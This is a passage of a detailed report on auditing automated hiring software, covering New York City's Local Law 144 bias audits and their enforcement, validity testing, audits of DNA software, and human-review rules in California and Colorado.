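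The vendor can create an alternative version of the tool by dropping an input, such as the deduction for employment gaps. The employer can also keep the scores but use them differently, for example by setting a pass mark and choosing at random among the applicants who reach it. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should consider such changes of method, and evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking applicants by score.

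Retraining the same model is another source. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the data, so repeating it with a different random seed can produce a model that is equally accurate overall but ranks individuals differently. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that such models can have materially different impacts. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, calls a search within one kind of model "vertical" and adds a "horizontal" search across different kinds. A vendor that only retrains its current model could miss a simpler kind of model that does better.

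The vendor also has to decide when to stop retraining. If it has retrained the model 50 times, and each run is equally likely to be the best, the chance that run 51 beats all the others is one in 51, or about 2%. To address how large the improvement might be, which that chance doesn't measure, *Statistical Guarantees* offers a stopping rule based on an algorithm that calculates, with high probability, the most that further retraining could achieve. The vendor could show a court that figure as evidence that it had searched long enough. The guarantee covers only retraining, so dropping an input or buying another product might still give a better result.

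The version with the best impact ratio in a search ranks first partly by luck. If a vendor tests 50 versions on the same 600 applicants and gets impact ratios from 0.78 to 0.93, the version at 0.93 probably happened to suit those applicants. The vendor should choose a version using one set of applicants and measure its impact ratio again on another.

Someone must then judge whether the alternative is good enough. If the current scores have a correlation of 0.30 with supervisors' ratings, and the scores without the deduction have a correlation of 0.29, no formula can determine whether the two versions are equally effective. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that the definition cannot be purely quantitative and has to rely on what is reasonable. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can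 search for alternatives, but they consider these limits weak, so the difficulty of searching does little to justify not trying.

In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". A drop from 0.30 to 0.29 would probably meet that standard. By contrast, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) cites legal scholarship saying that in many contexts defendants have a duty to search for alternatives. Title VII puts the burden of proof at this step on the plaintiff, which supports the Office's view. But the straightforward ways of searching require the trained model or much of its training data, as *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes, and a rejected applicant has neither. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a suit over insurance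 claims, the plaintiffs could only ask in their complaint whether an equally valid and less discriminatory way of processing claims was available.

The Office's opinion also makes it riskier for employers to search for alternative models on their own. It maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. If so, an employer could break the law by choosing the retrained model with the best impact ratio for Black applicants, although a plaintiff who found the same model could use it to prove the employer liable. Courts have not adopted that position for models chosen before anyone applies, and *Ricci* left room for employers to consider fairness when they design a test. An employer has a safer reason for dropping the deduction for gaps if it does so because it has checked and found that the deduction does not predict performance.

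## What happened when New York City required bias audits

New York City has run the longest US test of a mandatory, published bias audit. The city's Local Law 144 took effect on July 5, 2023, after two delays. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants about the tool. The law fixes the groups and the formula in advance, which removes much of the freedom that the warehouse employer's statistician had. But employers decide whether the law applies to them, and very few have published an audit.

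### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department recognises three situations in which software substantially assists or replaces judgment: when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

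If some of the warehouse jobs were in Queens, the law would cover the employer's software, because it rejects more than half of the applicants without anyone reading their applications. The law would also apply if the recruiter read every application and gave the software's score 40% of the weight, experience 35% and references 25%. If the recruiter then lowered the score's weight to 30% and raised that of references to 35%, the same software would fall outside the law, and no outsider would see the change.

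*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculations in a required bias audit. For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that only scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the sample median. The calculations cover sex, race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, but not age or disability. The auditor may exclude from the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

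Auditors normally use records of real applicants. An employer may rely on pooled records from many employers that use the same tool as long as it contributes its own, even if they are a tiny part of the pool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, and the rules give little guidance on where that data should come from.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has complied and may keep using the tool, although it could still face a claim under discrimination law. An employer that posts nothing risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 a day, even if its tool has a ratio of 0.95.

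The auditor must have no financial stake in the product or the employer's results, though the employer normally pays for the audit. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 and found little agreement on what else independence requires. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client on fixing the tool, while others thought anyone who did so was no longer an auditor. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, arguing that it was independent enough.

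### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The study counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers later pointed out, and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

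The 5% figure does not show how many employers complied with the law, because outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no audit on its website. The employer may not use an automated tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have received a bad result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law applied to 20 of the 391 employers, but only 9% if it applied to 200.

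Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another employer in the study had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Critics had predicted this. Groves and colleagues read 46 public comments on the final round of rule-making and found that civil society groups often wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. A narrow scope reasonably spares employers that barely use a score, and regulators often let businesses make the first judgment about whether a rule covers them. But nobody outside the company can easily check that judgment under this law, because applicants have no right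 to sue under it, employers do not have to register their tools, and the city keeps no public collection of audits.

California's register of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, allows a more useful measurement. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked all 522 registered brokers and found that only 9% had published every figure on consumer requests that the law required. Because every registered broker had to publish these figures, the researchers could count a missing figure as a violation. However, registration did not make the brokers comply, and the register omits companies that never sign up.

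New York employers also have a reason not to post their audits. The maximum daily penalty for one continuing violation adds up to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost more. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.6 makes that figure available to rejected applicants who might sue. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors in the interview study had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some interviewees thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

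Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the search began, and it did not reply to the researchers. Selective publication would explain why so few ratios were low, but the interviews cannot show how common it is.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If low ratios occurred at random at that earlier rate, about 42% of full audits would contain at least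 one.

The low ratios show that some employers publish unfavourable results. None of these ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. With so many comparisons, some low ratios for small groups will be due to chance, so the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate.

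Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect by assigning all of the unknown applicants to one group and assuming that the tool had selected either none or all of them. The warehouse software forwarded 84 of 200 women, and the sex of another 300 applicants is unknown. If all 300 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 84 ÷ 500, if none of them were forwarded, to 384 ÷ 500, if all of them were. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.34 and 1.54.

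On that extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead belonged to the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by publishing the selection rate of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, but the rules require them to publish only the number of these applicants.

The rules also forbid auditors from inferring race or sex, but some people interviewed by Groves and colleagues said auditors often infer them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male.

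Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the other 9%. In some audits that used test data, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores do not depend on sex or race, so with enough invented applicants, the ratios will be close to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

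Real records can be just as uninformative about a particular employer. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies used tools from the vendor HireVue and posted reports that appeared to contain results from the same analyses. The rules may allow this, but a person applying to JetBlue cannot tell from such a report how JetBlue's own applicants fared. Auditors can also choose which records to include. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

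Auditors who wanted better data often had to get it from the vendor, which has no duties under the law. Some vendors cited confidentiality agreements or the need to protect their systems. The rules do not specify how much access an auditor needs or whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). For the warehouse jobs, auditing the whole process could change the impact ratio from 0.84 to 1, because the employer hired 10% of each sex.

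Some auditors go further than the law requires. Lam and colleagues (*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024) have conducted audits under the law and added sections on governance and risk because they considered the mathematical tests insufficient. Several people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the law had prompted clients to take more interest in how they manage AI. But the law also lets auditors draw confident conclusions from weak evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that said tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

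### What the prescribed calculation misses

The median is a poor threshold for comparing scores if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. If 400 men and 200 women apply, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 15%, it might choose 72 men and 18 women, which is 18% of the men and 9% of the women, so the impact ratio at that cut-off would be 0.5.

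The department first proposed comparing average scores, then switched to the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that neither method can reliably detect bias because both miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They found that both measures seemed to underestimate bias in a series of theoretical examples and could do the same on data from a real recruitment tool. An auditor could avoid the problem by reporting the ratio at each employer's actual cut-off, but this is difficult when the data are pooled from employers with different cut-offs.

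The 2% rule also works badly. The city adopted it because results for very small groups are unreliable, but reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. An auditor may leave out a group of 900 in a pool of 50,000 applicants, though 900 is plenty for a useful test, but must include a group of seven in a pool of 300, which is far too few. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

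### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's policies, called the city's 311 line posing as people with complaints, and repeated the department's check of 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law, so it has a commercial interest in the law's enforcement.

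The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's office found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

All 32 companies had already published an audit, and researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed them. The recheck therefore shows that the department missed problems in documents it had, but not how many other employers failed to publish a required audit.

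Complaints were unlikely to fill that gap. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two real complaints in two years. A working phone line would not fully solve this, because applicants rarely know enough about an employer's software to tell whether the law covers it.

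Wright and colleagues had partly blamed the law for weak enforcement because they thought it gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the Comptroller's office concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely opens them. If the Comptroller is right, the department could have asked employers that had posted nothing how they used their software.

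The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly deadline, consult the technology office and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found.

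Limited resources do constrain the department, but its other argument is weak. An agency that waits for complaints, and whose phone line misdirects most of them, would have little evidence of violations even if they were widespread.

### What stricter enforcement could fix

Some of the law's failures come from its text, including the department's rules, some from the prescribed metric, and some from the department's work. A stricter department could correct only part of them without new rules:

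| Failure | Source | Could stricter enforcement fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers wrongly exempt themselves | Text and enforcement | Partly, by checking how they use the score |
| An employer can keep using a tool with a very low ratio | Text | No |
| Pooled results reveal little about one employer | Text | No |
| Auditors lack data on applicants' race or sex | Text | No |
| The test at the median misses a gap at the cut-off | Metric | No |
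| The 2% rule omits groups large enough to test | Metric | No |
| Reports omit required facts or are out of date | Enforcement | Yes |
| Complaints go to the wrong agency | Enforcement | Yes |

In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers without a follow-up may have stopped using their tools, which would have ended the duty to audit them, but the department could have asked them whether they had stopped.

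WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, had made the department more aggressive in his first ten months, with more money and staff. That describes the department's work as a whole, not only its work on hiring software. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described the city as developing a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers.

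In a demonstration of the warehouse employer's software, Levine's staff would see that the recruiter never sees the applications the software rejects. The employer could then no longer say that the score was only one factor among several, and it would have to publish an audit. Even if the audit showed an impact ratio of 0.5, Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the software.

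## Checking that the system works and that human review is real

Software that chose warehouse applicants at random would pass a disparity test and still be useless. If 60% of applicants could do the job well and the software forwarded a random half of all applicants, 60% of those forwarded would be good at the job, the same share as before screening. Half of the good applicants would be rejected for no reason. To rule this out, an assessor has to test the software's validity, meaning whether the score predicts what the employer says it predicts.

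### Whether the score predicts good work

The statistician first defines the outcome that matters. The software compares applicants with past hires, so the vendor may offer evidence that high scorers resemble the people recruiters used to choose, but this shows only that the software imitates recruiters. Supervisors' ratings measure job performance more directly, but a supervisor who is prejudiced against women will rate them unfairly low. The statistician chooses the number of orders each worker picks correctly per hour in the second half of their first year, and sets a target for good work. The statistician should do this before looking at the results, because someone who tries ten outcomes will often find one that the score predicts by chance.

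Suppose an employer has hired 200 warehouse workers who scored at least 60, the cut-off for those jobs, and all have stayed a year. The correlation between score and output is 0.20, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a score generally counts as job-related if the relationship is significant at the 5% level, as it is here. With only 50 hires, the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.45, and the employer could not tell whether scores were related to output.

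The next step is to compare errors by group. The table shows how many of the 200 met the target:

| Group | Scored 60 to 74 | Scored 75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 44 of 80 (55%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Women | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

Women in the lower band did better than men in the higher band. The score gives some information about men and apparently none about women, although 60 women are too few to be sure. A deduction for career gaps that are irrelevant to warehouse work would produce this pattern, because it would push capable women into the lower band. The overall correlation of 0.20 does not show this difference between men and women.

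All of these figures leave out the applicants whom the software rejected, who never had the chance to pick an order. Statisticians can partly correct for this. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 among all applicants but only 9 among hires, the ratio u is 15 ÷ 9, or 1.67, and the usual formula for the correlation among all applicants gives:

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.20 × 1.67 ÷ √(1 − 0.04 + 0.11) ≈ 0.32

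The formula assumes that the relationship continues in a straight line below the cut-off, where the employer has no data. It also assumes that the score alone decided who got in, but a recruiter who hired someone with a 61 probably saw something else in them. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had been overcorrecting for decades. They lowered the estimate for tests of general mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31. A vendor that reports a corrected figure should therefore also give the uncorrected one.

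A better remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. During a busy season, the employer could hire 60 applicants at random from below the cut-off. Suppose 15 of the 38 men (39%) and 15 of the 22 women (68%) meet the target. The software rejected 200 men and 116 women among the 600 applicants in the earlier disparity test, so at those rates about 79 of the rejected men and 79 of the rejected women would have met the target. If the forwarded applicants the employer didn't hire would have performed like those it did, about 123 of the forwarded men and 67 of the forwarded women would also have met it. The software therefore rejected 39% of the men and 54% of the women who would have met the target.

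The same figures show how useful the software is. About 58% of all 600 applicants were capable, compared with 67% of those it forwarded, a real but modest improvement to weigh against the capable people it rejected. In the experiment, 30 of the 60 random hires fell short of the target, compared with about 20 if the employer had hired in the usual way. Because the experiment is small, the true figure for rejected women could be anywhere from about 45% to 86%. It also covers only one job and one version of the model, so the employer cannot use it to defend the scoring of accountants.

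### How five DNA audits met a standard and left the question open

If a rule merely told the employer to "address" validity, the employer could comply by reporting only the correlation for 20 hires. The study of DNA software by Jin and colleagues shows in detail how this happens. Probabilistic genotyping software compares DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people, with a suspect's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. The analyst must first estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the result.

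A laboratory has to do its own tests of the software before using it in criminal cases. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for those tests. Jin and colleagues examined five reports on one product, STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. For every action that the standard says a laboratory "shall" take, the researchers looked for a passage that could satisfy the most permissive reading of the requirement, and they always found one.

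| What the standard's drafters intended | What the audits did | How the wording allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software together with its user | Two gave the software the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate | Accuracy and user input are separate requirements |
| Set the acceptable level of performance beforehand | Described results as "high" or "as expected" without having stated a target | Laboratories must "address" accuracy but need not define it |
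| Run enough tests on realistic samples | Used 17 five-person mixtures in one audit and 40 in another, without justifying either number | "Sufficient" has no definition |
| Mark out where the software is unreliable | Set no limits on the kinds of sample it may analyse | "Limitations" has no definition, and laboratories need not list them |
| Let outsiders check the results | Described samples vaguely and left out exact values | Laboratories must keep records, but the standard does not specify which results |

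The most damaging flaw was the lack of targets set in advance. In Maryland's audit, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software performed as expected. A defence lawyer or a prosecutor might disagree, but the laboratory had set no limit on error rates beforehand, so no result could have counted as a failure. New York's earlier report stated that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado's report advised analysts to be cautious in situations like those that had produced false negatives, but didn't forbid them to use the software in those situations.

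New York's later audit used analysts' estimates of the number of contributors, which were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures. Audits that gave the software the true number therefore tested it under conditions that analysts often cannot reproduce. The same report dealt with some of the software's errors by asserting that a trained analyst would notice the odd output and rerun the sample, but nobody tested whether analysts do this.

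These omissions matter in court. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. If a laboratory never sets such a range, a judge has less reason to exclude the results.

Only Maryland's report contained a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and three of the others predate it, so the study shows only that the audits *could* pass. An accrediting body might read the standard more strictly. At least 91 US laboratories use STRmix, and its developers supply a reporting template, so five similar reports may not represent the rest. Still, four of the five audits showed no sign of following the standard and could pass without any change, which counts against the standard.

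Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do and which steps come first. Under such a standard, the employer would write down the outcome, the lowest acceptable correlation and the jobs concerned before the statistician opens the records.

### When a human reviewer takes software outside the law

The New York laboratory relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes, and several state laws do the same. In California, hiring software can fall outside the rules on automated decision-making technology if a person's involvement meets a three-part test. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

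The employer's recruiter, who reads all 4,000 applications beside their scores, could fail any part of the test. If the vendor never explained what a score of 71 means, the recruiter does not know how to interpret it. A recruiter who looks only at the score has not analysed other information, and one who cannot forward anyone below the cut-off under company policy lacks the required authority. But the test sets no minimum review time or accuracy, and the employer decides for itself whether its review passes. The recruiter could review all 4,000 applications in ten hours, at nine seconds each, and the employer could still conclude that it did not need to do a risk assessment for them.

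Colorado's new act uses human review mainly as a remedy. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives a rejected applicant the right to ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. This definition is more demanding than California's, but the employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the employer rejected 3,400 Coloradans and 5% of them asked for review, 170 reviews of 15 minutes each would take about 43 hours. The act does not indicate whether that amount of review would be commercially reasonable.

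Human involvement also affects whether the Colorado act applies, because the act covers only technology that materially influences a decision. In a comment letter, the Future of Privacy Forum, or FPF (2026), lists four factors that determine coverage, including whether a person's review is meaningful.

Colorado's attorney general must settle the details in rules due by January 1, 2027. The first draft, published on August 11, 2026, appears in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under the draft, an employer would have to tell a rejected applicant what part human reviewers played, for example that the software's score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. Seyfarth, a law firm, describes the draft's review process as staffed and documented, with an independent reviewer where feasible.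 The draft also offers two competing tests for when a tool is covered, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

A second draft followed on October 6. It presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter who reached the same answer as the software on their own would trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often with more accurate software.

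Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But only the employer can find out how its recruiter reaches decisions, so it is reasonable to require the employer to produce the evidence. The Chamber's other main complaint about human review is weaker. The Chamber says that the act requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override, and that the draft goes further. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

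The technology trade association CCIA would narrow the act further. In its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), it asks the state to presume that the act doesn't cover general-purpose AI tools when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the tool's output. Authority is the easiest part of human review to put in a job description, but giving reviewers authority doesn't show that they use it.

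Consumer groups think the drafts are too lenient. EPIC and two other groups told the attorney general in October that companies could use several provisions to evade responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, proposed in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that companies should record what the reviewer actually considered. Such records would help a rejected applicant challenge a review that was only a formality. Enforcement may be light at first, because the state, as quoted by Crenshaw, intends to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

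### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California has also legislated on the use of automated systems after hiring. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026), but signed its successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of their own data.

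The act sets a weak standard for corroboration. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the data that produced the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker whose scanner recorded 62 orders an hour against a target of 80. A manager who opens the scanner's log and sees 62 has arguably corroborated the output, but if the scanner was faulty, the log will contain the same error. A manager who had to ask the worker or watch a shift might have discovered the fault. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final act does not.

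The legislature also removed workers' right to sue for damages, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Workers do get some help with proof, because once they have shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. To prove either, it will need better evidence than a manager's signature.

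### How far people defer to a score

Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers will use the training and authority they have. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, they chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Under some conditions the advice swayed even people who thought it was poor. The choices were hypothetical, so recruiters who have to work with the people they choose might take more care.

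Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

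Better software can make human review less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés to assess with an algorithm's help. Recruiters given a better algorithm spent less time and effort on the résumés, and judged them less accurately, than those given a worse one. An employer that has shown that its software is valid therefore has more reason to check on its recruiters.

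### Testing the reviewer

Employers can start with records they already have. From these they can calculate the override rate, which is the share of cases in which the recruiter departs from the software's recommendation. A rate of zero over thousands of cases suggests that nobody is reviewing the recommendations, but other rates are hard to interpret. Employers can also check the time spent on each case. If a recruiter spent nine seconds on a two-page application, they can't have read it. Longer times are weaker evidence, because the recruiter may have left the application open while doing something else.

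An employer can measure the software's influence by hiding its score from the recruiter for a random half of applications. Suppose there are 400 applications, and the recruiter agrees with the software in 198 of the 200 cases with a visible score and 140 of the 200 without. Seeing the score then raises agreement from 70% to 99%, which is strong evidence that it influences decisions. If agreement is 98% either way, the recruiter is reaching the same conclusions independently. Crenshaw wants Colorado's rules to make this distinction, and an employer could use the second result to rebut the presumption. The test doesn't show whether the decisions are right, though, because the recruiter and the software may share the same prejudice.

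Seeded errors test whether the recruiter catches mistakes. The employer mixes in applications for which it knows the right recommendation, but attaches the wrong one. Airport security agencies do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. For example, the software might appear to reject a forklift driver who has the required certificate and five years' experience. The applications should be invented or old, so that no real applicant suffers if the recruiter misses the error.

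Suppose the recruiter reviews 4,000 recommendations and overrides 40, or 1%. The employer can't conclude from this that the software is wrong only 1% of the time, because both situations in the table would produce the same figure. In both, every override is correct, and the employer adds 50 seeded errors.

| | Good software, attentive recruiter | Poor software, inattentive recruiter |
|---|---|---|
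| Wrong recommendations among the 4,000 | 48 | 400 |
| Overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong recommendations that stand | 8 | 360 |
| Seeded errors caught | 42 of 50 (84%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Before the seeding, the employer can see only the second and third rows, which are identical for the two recruiters. Afterwards it can tell the recruiters apart, and can estimate how many errors the software made by dividing the number of correct overrides by the share of seeded errors caught. This gives 40 ÷ 0.84, or about 48 errors, for the attentive recruiter and 40 ÷ 0.10, or 400, for the inattentive one. With fifty seeds the second estimate is rough, with a plausible range of about 180 to 1,200 errors, but even the low end is well above 48.

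The estimate depends on the seeded errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the seeds are obvious errors, such as a missing certificate, a recruiter could catch every one and still miss the software's most damaging mistake, such as a score that is ten points too low because of a career gap. The employer should also seed some correct recommendations, because a recruiter who overrode everything would catch all 50 errors. It should keep seeding at unpredictable times, because a recruiter who knows when the test is will read more carefully then.

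## What an auditor must be given to reach a sound finding

An employer can hide scores from its recruiter, insert deliberate errors and count outcomes because it controls the hiring process. An outside auditor can run only the tests that the employer and the vendor make possible. External researchers often have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a system and see its outputs. A company's own staff may have white-box access, which includes the model's internal calculations, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) explains.

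Auditors in other fields get more access than auditors of AI systems do. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), nursing-home inspectors enter the premises and financial auditors see the company's records. People who investigate AI systems often take legal risks to get comparable access. If a company does cooperate, its contract with the auditor may limit what the auditor can publish, as happened in an audit of Pymetrics, a vendor of hiring software.

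### What each kind of access can settle

An auditor of the scoring software might receive any of seven things:

| What the auditor receives | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the vendor planned to deduct points for career gaps, and what data it used for training | Whether the software works as described |
| Query access | How many points a gap costs | How many real applicants have gaps |
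| Outcome data | Whether women get through less often, and whether high scorers work well | What causes a difference |
| Logs | Which version scored each applicant, and how long the recruiter spent | Why the score was high or low |
| Model internals | Which inputs affect the score, including some that nobody thought to test | The effect on the people who actually apply |
| Staff interviews | Why the vendor added the deduction, and whether anyone objected | Anything the staff don't know or won't disclose |
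| Computing power | Whether a retrained version would work as well with a smaller difference | Everything, unless the auditor also has a model or data |

An auditor who already suspects the deduction needs only query access to measure it. They can submit 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year gap. If the version with the gap scores eight points lower every time, they have found the deduction without seeing any code.

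Finding a problem that nobody suspects is much harder. Twelve yes-or-no screening questions have 4,096 possible combinations of answers, and an auditor could submit them all. With five possible answers to each question, there are about 244 million combinations, and the number of possible work histories is practically unlimited. The auditor can learn where to look from documents, the system's internals or a talk with the vendor's engineers.

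### The 2024 argument for deeper access

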